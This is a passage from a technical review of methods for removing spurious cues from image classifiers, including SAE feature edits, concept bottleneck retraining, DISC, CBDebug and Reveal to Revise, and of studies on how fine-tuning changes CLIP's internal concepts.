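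The researchers tried to repair this kind of error in seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported spurious cues. For each class, they built a small circuit from one picture containing the cue, identified the spurious feature by eye, and removed it. They then used the same AUC measure as in the ox audit to compare the class scores of real examples with those of pictures that contained only the cue.

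| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One spurious feature removed | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

SpuFix, an earlier repair method, analyses all the training pictures of a class. Removing a feature found in just one picture achieves about four-fifths of SpuFix's gain. The ViT in this experiment learned from ImageNet labels, and such models tend to store the same property in many components. The result is therefore evidence that editing the shared vector can work where removing a few heads might not.

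The classes and their cues were already known, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find an unsuspected bias. The accuracy figure covers all 1,000 classes, so it could hide a larger loss on the seven repaired ones. A general drop in the "freight car" score might also change the AUC, so removing "container" or "wheel" instead of "graffiti" would be a natural control.

### Amplifying features without labels

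Chatzoudis and colleagues use SAE features to improve classification in general rather than to fix a particular error. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), multiplies every active feature of CLIP's final class token by the same factor γ. It scales the resulting change by λ, adds it to the original vector x, and restores the vector's original length. The method doesn't require anyone to choose or name features, and the SAE can be trained on unlabelled images alone.

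The algebra shows what this does. Let b be the SAE's learned offset, which lies close to the average vector, and let ε be the reconstruction minus x. Before the length is restored, the new vector is

x′ = x + α(x − b) + αε, with α = λ(γ − 1)

So the method moves each picture away from the average picture and adds some reconstruction error. The settings γ and λ affect the result only through α, so they work as a single setting. The best values on CIFAR-100, γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, give α = 1.05, which roughly doubles each picture's distance from the average.

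If we ignore the error and CLIP's final normalisation, the effect on each class is

new score = (1 + α) × score of this picture − α × score of the average picture

If a class scores highly on almost everything, its score therefore falls relative to those of more distinctive classes. This may explain why the largest gains were in classes that CLIP often confused with a similar one. For example, accuracy on tractors, which CLIP often labelled "lawn mower", rose from 55% to 80%.

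With an SAE trained on each dataset's own pictures, VS2 improved CLIP ViT-B/32 on all nine datasets. The researchers also trained one shared SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB and Tiny-ImageNet together and applied it everywhere:

| Dataset | Unchanged CLIP | Change, own SAE | Change, shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.8% | +0.9 | −3.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | +1.5 | +3.1 |
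| Aircraft | 24.9% | +2.8 | −6.3 |
| Food101 | 80.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Flower102 | 63.7% | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Caltech101 | 78.5% | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | +3.0 | −6.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | +3.0 | −0.9 |

Amplification hurts when the SAE reconstructs the pictures badly, since α multiplies the error too. On CUB, the shared SAE's squared error was 1.93 times the error from using the average vector for every picture. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 0.21. CUB was part of the shared SAE's training data, so including a dataset in training doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction.

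As a safeguard, the researchers skip the edit for any picture whose error exceeds a threshold. On Aircraft and SUN, this restores accuracy to about the level of unchanged CLIP. On EuroSAT, the strictest threshold gave 30.4% accuracy, lower than CLIP with no edit or with the edit on every picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loosest threshold skipped the edit on only 0.7% of the pictures, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower than without the safeguard. Skipping the edit on 0.7% of the pictures can lower accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

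It is unclear whether VS2 needs sparse features. Subtracting the average vector directly would require no SAE and add no reconstruction error, but Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report this comparison. They do report a similar one for an extended method. This method finds the 50 most similar training pictures, then moves the vector towards those that share the most common predicted label and away from the rest. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, it raised accuracy from 64.0% to 79.1% using SAE features and to 79.0% using ordinary CLIP vectors, so nearly all of the gain came from the neighbouring pictures. The sparse features made a clearer difference on CUB with ViT-B/32, where ordinary vectors lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 47.9% and SAE features raised it to 52.8%.

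## Repairing a model by retraining it with concept feedback

Editing a trained model can only make it rely more on features it has already learned. If a classifier learned to tell birds apart by their backgrounds and never learned what a duck's bill looks like, deleting the "forest" concept leaves it with few useful features. An edit also misses any copy of the cue outside the part it changes, as apparently happened in Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma detector. In both cases the model has to be retrained, and the concept found in the diagnosis determines how the training should change.

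### Setting a concept's weight to zero

The simplest concept feedback involves no retraining, and its shortcomings motivated later methods. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts trained image models into concept bottleneck models. If every table in the training pictures has a dog beside it, "dog" gets a large weight for the class "table", and a person can set that weight to zero. A second version also scales up the class's remaining positive weights until they add up to the original total.

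The researchers tried this on ten shifts of this kind from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. The underlying model was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Average accuracy after the shift was:

| | Unedited | Weight set to zero | Zero, then rescaled | Fine-tuned on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
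| Bottleneck with a residual part | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

The rescaled edit achieves almost half the gain of fine-tuning without using any pictures from the new setting. About two thirds of its gain comes from the rescaling. When a table appears without a dog, its score lacks the points that "dog" used to add. Setting the weight for "dog" to zero doesn't restore those points, but raising the other weights can make up for them.

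The residual part carries information that bypasses the named concepts, which can include information about the dog that the edit doesn't change. This probably explains why the gain falls from about nine points to six.

In these tests the researchers knew the cue. They then asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to find the cue themselves in nine similar tasks by looking at the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class. Participants removed between three and four concepts per task, in 34 seconds on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random from the list lowered it to 60.4%. These figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits reduced accuracy on the others.

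A person spends about half a minute on each class. Training the final layer requires class labels. Each concept needs about 50 pairs of example pictures, or only a name if CLIP's text encoder supplies the direction.

### Why the cue comes back

Even without a residual part, a bottleneck can relearn the cue through its other concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows this with a bottleneck built on CLIP ViT-L/14 and trained on Waterbirds. Its five strongest concepts for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". After people removed the background concepts and the researchers retrained the final layer on the same pictures, "bamboo" entered the top five. In a MetaShift task of telling cats from dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and both suggest that a picture was taken indoors. People could flag only concepts the model was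 already using, which may be why nobody had flagged the replacements.

A concept with a reasonable name can also leak information about the background. Both the original list and the retrained one contain "tree-clinging-like body". A careful person would keep this concept because it describes a bird's posture, but CLIP's vector for the phrase probably responds to trees as well.

*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids retraining by using the trained bottleneck to estimate the parameters that training without the deleted concept would have produced. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses similar formulas. This saves time, but the estimate still approximates a model trained on the same pictures, in which bamboo predicts landbirds as well as before. Preventing the model from learning that association requires changing the data or the training objective.

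### Discover and Cure

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DISC, an early method that changes the data. DISC looks for concepts whose usefulness varies between subsets of the training pictures. For example, a cat's shape helps to recognise cats in every subset, while a bed helps only in subsets where cats lie on beds.

1. Train an ordinary classifier and cluster each class's pictures by the classifier's representations and predictions. Join one cluster from each class to form an "environment". Waterbirds gets three.
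2. For each environment j, compute the gradient Mⱼ of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights. The product of Mⱼ with the direction vᵢ of concept i measures how strongly that environment would change each class's use of the concept.
3. Take the class most closely tied to the concept, and calculate the variance of its value across the environments. This is the concept's sensitivity.
4. Blend generated pictures of the most sensitive concepts into training pictures of the other classes, keeping their labels: x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x_concept. If beds go with cats, dogs get beds too.
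5. Update the model and repeat steps 2 to 4 in every epoch, with newly combined clusters.

The concept pictures come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which made 200 for each of 224 concepts. The table compares DISC with some of the other training methods, including Just Train Twice (JTT) and GroupDRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra weight to groups with a high loss. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy. For skin lesions, the score is the AUC, here the probability that the model ranks a melanoma above a benign lesion:

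| Training method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 0.364 |
| Ordinary, with augmented pictures | 65.7% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 0.389 |
| GroupDRO | 66.0% | 90.6% | 30.8% | 0.364 |
| JTT | 64.6% | 86.7% | 33.4% | 0.338 |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 0.551 |

All these models are convolutional networks. The clearest gain is on MetaShift. On satellite images, DISC is only 0.4 points ahead of ordinary augmentation, well within the variation between runs. The gain on skin lesions is large, but it only raises the score from far below 0.5, the score for guessing, to slightly above it. The starting score is so low because the test pictures reverse the correlations in the training set.

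The training images don't need concept labels, but a person has to choose which of six concept categories suit the dataset, such as colours, textures and nature for Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the researchers also gave extra weight to the minority groups, which required background labels. GroupDRO, which needs the same labels, does better on this dataset.

If a spurious cue appears in every picture of a class, its effect doesn't vary and DISC cannot distinguish it from a genuine feature, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The opposite error also seems possible. Bright plumage that only the males of a species have is good evidence of the species, but its effect would vary between clusters. The variance criterion does appear to help, because choosing the concept pictures at random worked less well. DISC also copes with missing concepts. When "bamboo" and "forest" were removed from the concept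 bank, it selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points.

### CBDebug: from flagged concepts to reweighted pictures

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, reuses DISC's generated pictures but has a person choose the cues. It works on any bottleneck whose concepts have explanations that people can inspect.

1. **Removal.** A person looks through the concepts that the model uses and flags the ones that should not matter. The method removes them from the bottleneck.
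2. **Labelling.** The trained bottleneck scores every training picture on the flagged concepts. These scores stand in for background labels that nobody has to write.
3. **Reweighting.** Pictures whose flagged concepts rarely occur with their class get a high weight.
4. **Augmentation.** Pictures with a low weight are likely to get a flagged concept mixed in, with no change to their class label.
5. **Retraining.** The model trains again on the weighted and augmented pictures.

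For step 3, the researchers use permutation weighting. They put each picture's flagged-concept scores v next to its class y, then make a second copy of the list with the classes shuffled, which breaks any link between the two. A small classifier learns to tell the lists apart. If η is its estimated probability that a pair (y, v) comes from the shuffled list, the picture's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

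A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the real list and common in the shuffled one, so its weight is high. The average weights on Waterbirds, using one person's feedback, show how well the estimated labels work. The last column gives the weights that the same formula would produce from the true backgrounds:

| Group | Training pictures | CBDebug's weight | Weight from true backgrounds |
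|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug's weights are in the right order, but they correct too little. With weights based on the true backgrounds, 26% of the weighted pictures of each bird type would have water backgrounds. With CBDebug's weights, the share is about 12% for landbirds and 61% for waterbirds, so the background still helps to predict the class, though much less than before.

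The augmentation in step 4 is meant to close some of this gap. For a bottleneck with text concepts, it blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated image of a flagged concept. This could add bamboo to a picture of a duck on a lake. But the method picks the concept at random from all the flagged ones, so it could just as easily add more water.

### What CBDebug achieves

Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net, built here on a convolutional network, learns between 100 and 200 concepts in the form of typical image patches, and the researchers retrained all of it. The other was a post-hoc bottleneck on CLIP ViT-L/14 with only 10 to 30 active text concepts, of which they retrained just the final layer. Six computer science graduate students flagged the concepts. Worst-group accuracy was:

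| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | CLIP, Waterbirds | CLIP, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

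Removal alone helps PIP-Net slightly but damages the CLIP bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the smaller bottleneck had relied on the background instead of useful bird concepts, so removing the background left it with little to use. CBDebug improves on the original model in all four cases.

The largest gain in the table, 26 points on Waterbirds with CLIP, has a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone does slightly better. The model also started about 20 points below zero-shot CLIP models of this size, so most of the gain may undo damage caused by training the bottleneck on biased pictures. The final score of 51.9% is well below what the better head edits reached without retraining, although the CLIP weights and the classifiers differ.

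In the PIP-Net experiments, the researchers also compared CBDebug with two methods that use neither concepts nor group labels. Learning from Failure, the better of the two, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug beat it by four points on Waterbirds and by about one on MetaShift, where the standard deviations are larger than the difference.

A language model can replace the human reviewers if the concepts are words. When GPT-3.5-turbo flagged concepts for the CLIP bottleneck, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. With an encoder trained on biomedical images, the AUC on skin lesions rose from 0.393 to 0.580 (standard deviation 0.116). Reweighting alone again did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA.

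CBDebug needs class labels and one pass through the concept list, but no background labels. People agreed on 98% of PIP-Net's concepts for Waterbirds but only 51% of the text concepts, so patches may be easier to judge than short phrases. Someone also has to prepare the text vocabulary. The researchers added bird attributes to the Waterbirds bank because the standard list had no concepts that distinguish the two bird types well. Flagging a concept removes it for every class, which is a problem if "water" is misleading for ducks but legitimate evidence for boats.

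### Penalising attention to an artefact: Reveal to Revise

Another option is to leave the pictures unchanged and add a penalty to the loss whenever the model relies on the cue. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) builds this penalty into a repair cycle for medical images and applies it to photographs of skin lesions and to hand X-rays used to estimate a child's bone age. All three networks it repairs (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) are convolutional.

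1. **Reveal.** Cluster the model's explanations of its predictions and look for unusual groups, or inspect the pictures in which each internal concept contributed most.
2. **Locate.** Use the pictures found this way to learn a direction for the artefact in the model's representation. Trace that direction back to the pixels to get a mask of the artefact in each picture.
3. **Revise.** Fine-tune the last layers with a correction against the artefact.
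4. **Evaluate.** Paste the artefact into test pictures, check how far accuracy falls, and start again if another artefact turns up.

In the X-rays, concept inspection in step 1 found an unexpected cue that the clustering missed. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand. Because the dataset scales all hands to similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, so its size indicates the child's age.

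Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections. Projective ClArC is an edit at inference, which sets the representation's component along the artefact direction to its average level in clean pictures. Augmentive ClArC changes the training instead, by adding the artefact direction to every picture's representation during fine-tuning, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty to the loss:

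penalty = (|g| · m) / (‖g‖ ‖m‖)

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels and m is the mask, with 1 inside the artefact and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large when small changes to the artefact would change the score.

For a controlled test, the researchers had written a short text into some training pictures of one skin-lesion class. Accuracy with this text in every test picture was:

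| Model | No correction | Edit at inference | Direction added in training | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 21.0% | 32.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.6% | 34.4% | 45.3% | 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2% | 29.8% | 79.4% | 65.9% |

This is the most direct evidence here that retraining can succeed where an edit at inference fails, because both ClArC versions use the same kind of artefact direction. VGG-16 still performs poorly with every correction. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the artefact's signal in this network was too strong to overcome by fine-tuning the last layers.

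The benefit was much smaller with a real artefact, plasters on the skin. On pictures with an added plaster, the RRR penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.4% for VGG-16 and from 76.8% to 77.1% for ResNet-18, but did not raise it for EfficientNet-B0. In all three models, it reduced the plaster's share of the relevance, which is each pixel's contribution to the score according to an explanation method. But relevance is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. When augmentive ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, the share of relevance on the text hardly changed (63.9% before, 65.6% after).

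The cycle can handle several artefacts in turn. The researchers corrected VGG-16's reliance on skin markers, then plasters, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties so that the network didn't relearn the old cues. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed close to 80% throughout.

A person has to examine the clusters or concepts and decide which are artefacts. The masks and the labels for affected pictures are then generated largely automatically, and the only other labels needed are the diagnoses or ages. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the labelling step by using the learned direction to search for affected pictures that the first pass missed, then updating the labels and the direction.

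### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

Reveal to Revise penalises relevance on a known artefact. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, start instead from the features that ought to matter, so nobody has to find the bias first. Their method is designed mainly for vision transformers:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists visible concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird.
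2. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, looks for each concept in 30 pictures of the class. The method keeps concepts found in at least 15% of them. For 500 ImageNet classes this left 1,852 concepts.
3. GroundedSAM marks the remaining concepts in each training picture, and the method merges the marked regions into a single mask.
4. A technique called AttnLRP traces the class score back through the transformer to give each patch p a relevance Φₚ between 0 and 1.
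5. Fine-tuning raises the relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside.

The loss is

L = 0.8 × (0.5 L_in + 1.2 L_out) + 0.2 L_class

where L_in is the average of −log Φₚ inside the mask and L_out the average of −log(1 − Φₚ) outside it. L_class holds the model to its own original type of answer, by treating the class it currently predicts as correct, even when that class is wrong. Using the true labels there gave smaller gains on the shifted test sets.

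The method guides the model's attention towards regions that contain concepts, but it doesn't decompose the representation. After the masks for "beak" and "wings" are merged, the method no longer uses their names. The loss measures only whether the patches showing a beak contribute to the score, not whether the model recognises a beak.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The researchers evaluated the models on five shifted test sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ImageNet models tend to get wrong. ObjectNet varies an object's pose, background and viewpoint, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. SI-Score places objects at different locations, rotations and sizes. To test whether concepts help, the researchers repeated the training with masks of the whole object. Accuracy for ViT-B was:

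| Test set | Original | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |

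Most of the improvement comes from simply directing the model towards the object. Concept masks add about two points over object masks on ImageNet-A and less than one on each of the other shifted sets, and the pattern is the same for DINOv2. The two-point gain is uncertain because the paper's figures for concept masks with ViT-B on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.8% between experiments. Concept masks have a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet, where object masks lower accuracy by about one point and concept masks raise it by one.

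Another experiment suggests that most of the improvement comes from penalising relevance in the background. Without L_out, the term that does this, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.11% to 19.1%. Without L_in, the term that draws relevance to the concepts, it was almost unchanged at 24.10%, though accuracy on art and cartoons fell by two points. The gains also extend to classes left out of fine-tuning. Averaged over four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the classes used in training and by 8.0 for the rest, so the models had learned something more general than where to look for particular objects.

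The only human labels are the class names, and nobody draws masks or reviews concepts. Methods that use object masks can also avoid extra human labelling, since prompting GroundedSAM with the class name worked about as well as using human annotations. The lack of review is also a disadvantage, because the concept lists may include context such as water, which Elisha and colleagues regard as useful for recognising a duck. If a model already relies too much on water, this could strengthen that reliance, and nobody checks the list to remove it.

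The automatic steps also limit where the method can be used. GroundedSAM often misses parts that cover less than 2% of the picture, such as the beak of a distant bird. The researchers warn that GPT-4o-mini's concepts may be imprecise or incomplete for medical and satellite images, and they recommend a specialised language model or a list written by experts. They tested the method only on ImageNet classes, so its benefit in those fields is unknown.

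## What fine-tuning does to a model's concepts

Fine-tuning can improve a model by teaching it new concepts or by changing how it uses the ones it has. If training on flower photographs mainly makes CLIP rely more on petal shape, which it already represents, an engineer could make the same change directly, using a concept dictionary built before fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning creates new concepts, that dictionary has no entries for them, and its labels may be wrong for the adapted model.

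In CLIP, each concept adds z_k (d_k · t) to the score for a class, where z_k is the concept's activation, d_k its direction and t the text vector of the class. Fine-tuning can change any of these three terms. Remapping changes t, and therefore which classes each concept supports. Reweighting changes z_k, making some concepts stronger and others weaker. Training can also change d_k, either by replacing a concept or by rotating it, which means that the model still represents the concept but in a different direction. With a dictionary learned before fine-tuning, a rotated concept can easily look like a lost one.

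### Adaptation with prompts

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies MaPLe, an adaptation method that leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. MaPLe adds a few learned vectors, called prompts, to the inputs and first few layers of the image and text encoders, and trains only these vectors. For each of 11 datasets, it learned from a few pictures per class, using half of the classes.

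To compare CLIP with and without the prompts, the researchers trained an SAE called PatchSAE on ImageNet pictures. It has 49,152 features and decomposes every token in the eleventh of ViT-B/16's 12 layers. For each class, they counted the patches on which each feature was active and compared the counts before and after adaptation. A feature's count was "high" or "low" according to cut-offs based on the 50th and 100th highest values. For the classes used in training, the average numbers of features per class were:

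| Dataset | High before and after | High only before | High only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Human actions | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7% | 31.2% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

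The clearest evidence of reuse comes from flowers, where accuracy rose by 32 points while the set of strongly active features hardly changed. Accuracy on flower species left out of training fell from 69.3% to 68.4%. This also fits remapping, since prompts that made CLIP better at recognizing flowers in general should have helped with those species.

In a second experiment, Lim and colleagues rebuilt the layer's output from only the few features most often active for a class. With the same number of features, the adapted model classified better than the original, whichever model they used to select the features. They conclude that existing concepts can explain most of the gains, but they don't calculate the share.

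Satellite images are the exception. More than a third of the features that were highly active after adaptation had low activity before it, and many of the newly active features were class-specific. However, PatchSAE had learned these features from the original CLIP's responses to ImageNet, so CLIP already had them, and the prompts made it apply them to satellite images.

The method was unlikely to find entirely new concepts, because an SAE trained on the original CLIP has no features for them. The researchers trained another SAE on a version of CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet, and got similar results when they kept or removed features. But adaptation changed little on ImageNet, so this is weak evidence about satellite images. Counting patches also doesn't detect reweighting, since a feature that doubles in strength on the same patches keeps the same count.

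It is also unclear where the remapping happens. MaPLe's text prompts change the class vectors t directly, and this alone could produce much of the gain. Combining the adapted text encoder with the original image encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the changed class vectors.

### Attention weights before and after training

Gentile and colleagues used SITH, their method for labelling the directions in a head's weights, to look for changes in those weights after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 separately on flowers, pets and birds, for ten epochs each. In one version, they trained the value and output matrices of the last four layers in full. In another, they used rank-8 LoRA, which learns a small correction to each matrix.

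They then matched each of a head's original writing directions v with one of its new writing directions v′, and calculated

similarity = √( Σ (|v · v′| σ σ′)² / Σ (σ σ′)² )

where σ and σ′ are the singular values. The top sum runs over the matched pairs and the bottom one over pairs of equal rank. The result is 1 when every direction has an exact counterpart. Gentile and colleagues found high similarity for all three datasets and both kinds of training, and they conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights a stable set of features.

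A head's strongest directions dominate the similarity score. Suppose a head has two channels with singular values of 2 and 1, and training replaces the weaker channel's writing direction with an unrelated one. The score is still √(16/17), or about 0.97. A head with 64 channels could therefore learn several new weak directions with little effect on the score.

To find out what the training had added, the researchers subtracted the old value-output matrix from the new one and labelled the writing directions of the difference, ΔW. The change in the weights was small, but a language model judged most of these directions relevant to the training data. The relevant ones included "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset, "english bulldog" for pets and "chiffchaff" for birds.

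These labels don't distinguish reweighting from learning something new. If training had only changed the singular values, the difference would act on a token z as

ΔW z = Σ (σ′ⱼ − σⱼ)(uⱼ · z) vⱼ

where uⱼ and vⱼ are the head's original reading and writing directions. The directions of ΔW would then be the ones that the head already had. Comparing the two sets would test the claim of reweighting more directly than asking whether "chiffchaff" is a bird.

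The design also guaranteed some of the stability, because the first 20 layers, the feed-forward networks and the matrices that control attention all kept their original weights. The trained heads could combine and pass on visual features from the earlier layers in new ways, but those layers could not learn to detect anything new.

### Drift after training on ImageNet

The evidence for replacement comes from more extensive training. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained the whole image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 and a linear classifier on ImageNet for ten epochs. They measured how far the final image vectors had moved and used the results to motivate SAE-FT, a training method that limits such changes.

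Their measure of overall similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one subtracts the average image vector and takes the dot product of every pair of pictures. If K_ij is the dot product of pictures i and j in the original model, and L_ij is the same for the fine-tuned one, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. It equals 1 if both models arrange the pictures the same way, even if training has rotated or resized the whole arrangement.

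The other two measures use an SAE trained on the original model, with 2,048 features of which 16 are active per picture. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = (average of ‖v − v̂‖²) / (average of ‖v − v̄‖²)

where v̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and v̄ the average vector. A value of 0 is perfect, and a value above 1 means that using the average vector for every picture would give a smaller error. Feature overlap compares the active features for the same picture in the two models and gives the share that is active in both.

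| Model | CKA with original | FVU | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% |

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The penalty in the last row is the squared distance between a picture's new and original vectors. The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers, so they may not be from the same training runs as the drift measurements.

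Morelli and colleagues interpret the results as showing that ordinary fine-tuning removes about 80% of the model's concepts and changes the basis of its representation. The drift is large, but each of the three measures could give a poor score even if most of the concepts survived.

Reweighting alone can lower CKA. Suppose ten uncorrelated concepts vary equally across pictures, and training triples the strength of one. No direction changes, but CKA falls to (9 + 9)/(√10 × √90) = 0.60, if we ignore the rescaling of vectors to length 1. ImageNet training could plausibly strengthen the concepts that separate its 1,000 classes and weaken the rest. A harmless rotation of the whole space cannot by itself explain a CKA of 0.40, because such rotations don't change CKA.

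A change that carries no information about individual pictures can raise the FVU. If training added the same vector to every picture's activations and the SAE could not reconstruct it, the error would grow while the variance stayed the same. The shift would not affect CKA, which subtracts the average.

The 19% overlap means that between three and five of a picture's 16 features remained active, depending on whether "overall active" features are counted once or separately for each model. The overlap is measured one picture at a time, so it doesn't show that the model has lost the other features altogether. The old dictionary also describes the new vectors so badly (FVU 1.28) that we can learn little about them from its list of active features.

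The row with the drift penalty shows how sensitive overlap is. The image vectors keep almost exactly their original arrangement and the SAE reconstructs them almost as well as before, yet a third of the features don't overlap. Morelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the model adapts which features it uses. But some of the mismatch may come from features near the cut-off for the top 16, which a small disturbance can move in or out. Adding random noise to the original vectors, of the same size as the change from fine-tuning, would show how much.

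The same row is also the best evidence that learning ImageNet doesn't require new concepts, since accuracy rose by more than 14 points while CKA stayed at 1.00. The linear classifier was trained along with the encoder, so part of this gain may well come from remapping, as with MaPLe. WiSE-FT undoes much of the drift without losing accuracy, which also suggests that much of the replacement in ordinary fine-tuning is unnecessary for the task.

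### Do the findings conflict?

The conclusions disagree, since Gentile and colleagues describe a stable basis and Morelli and colleagues one that training fundamentally alters. The measurements themselves are compatible, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Lim and colleagues | Gentile and colleagues | Morelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
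| Training data | A few pictures per class, 11 datasets | Flowers, pets, birds | All of ImageNet |
| What training changed | Added prompts | Value and output matrices, last four layers | Whole image encoder and classifier |
| What they compared | Active features in layer 11 | Writing directions in the weights | Final image vectors |

The closest comparison is between MaPLe and ordinary fine-tuning, because both used CLIP ViT-B/16 and included ImageNet. With MaPLe, the average ImageNet class lost 0.02 of its roughly 11 strongly active features. After ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was 19%. The model and dataset cannot explain the difference, so the adaptation method is the most likely cause. But the measures also differ, because counts summed over a whole class even out the changes in single pictures that overlap captures.

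Fine-tuning can also change a model's outputs while leaving its weights nearly the same, because an image vector depends on every layer and small changes in many layers can add up. A head that writes the same directions as before will produce different outputs if it attends to different patches or if the patch vectors that reach it have changed.

The evidence so far supports reuse when most of the model is frozen. After full fine-tuning, it remains unclear whether the old concepts have disappeared or only moved. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a study of a language model, also applies the original model's SAEs after training and treats any change in their features as a shift in the representation. This is reasonable because the SAEs themselves don't change, but the representation can shift without losing a concept. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision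 Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score from a fixed SAE can also mean that the model has rotated the feature or split it into several. Rotation is a realistic possibility, since *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a language model to work with images rotates its features.

### An experiment that would decide it

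The experiment should adapt one model to the same data in several ways and apply the same measures to every version:

1. Adapt CLIP ViT-B/16 to ImageNet and to satellite images, using prompts, training of the late value and output matrices, and full fine-tuning. Compare versions of equal accuracy where possible.
2. Train a new SAE on each adapted model, and look for a counterpart to each of the original model's features.
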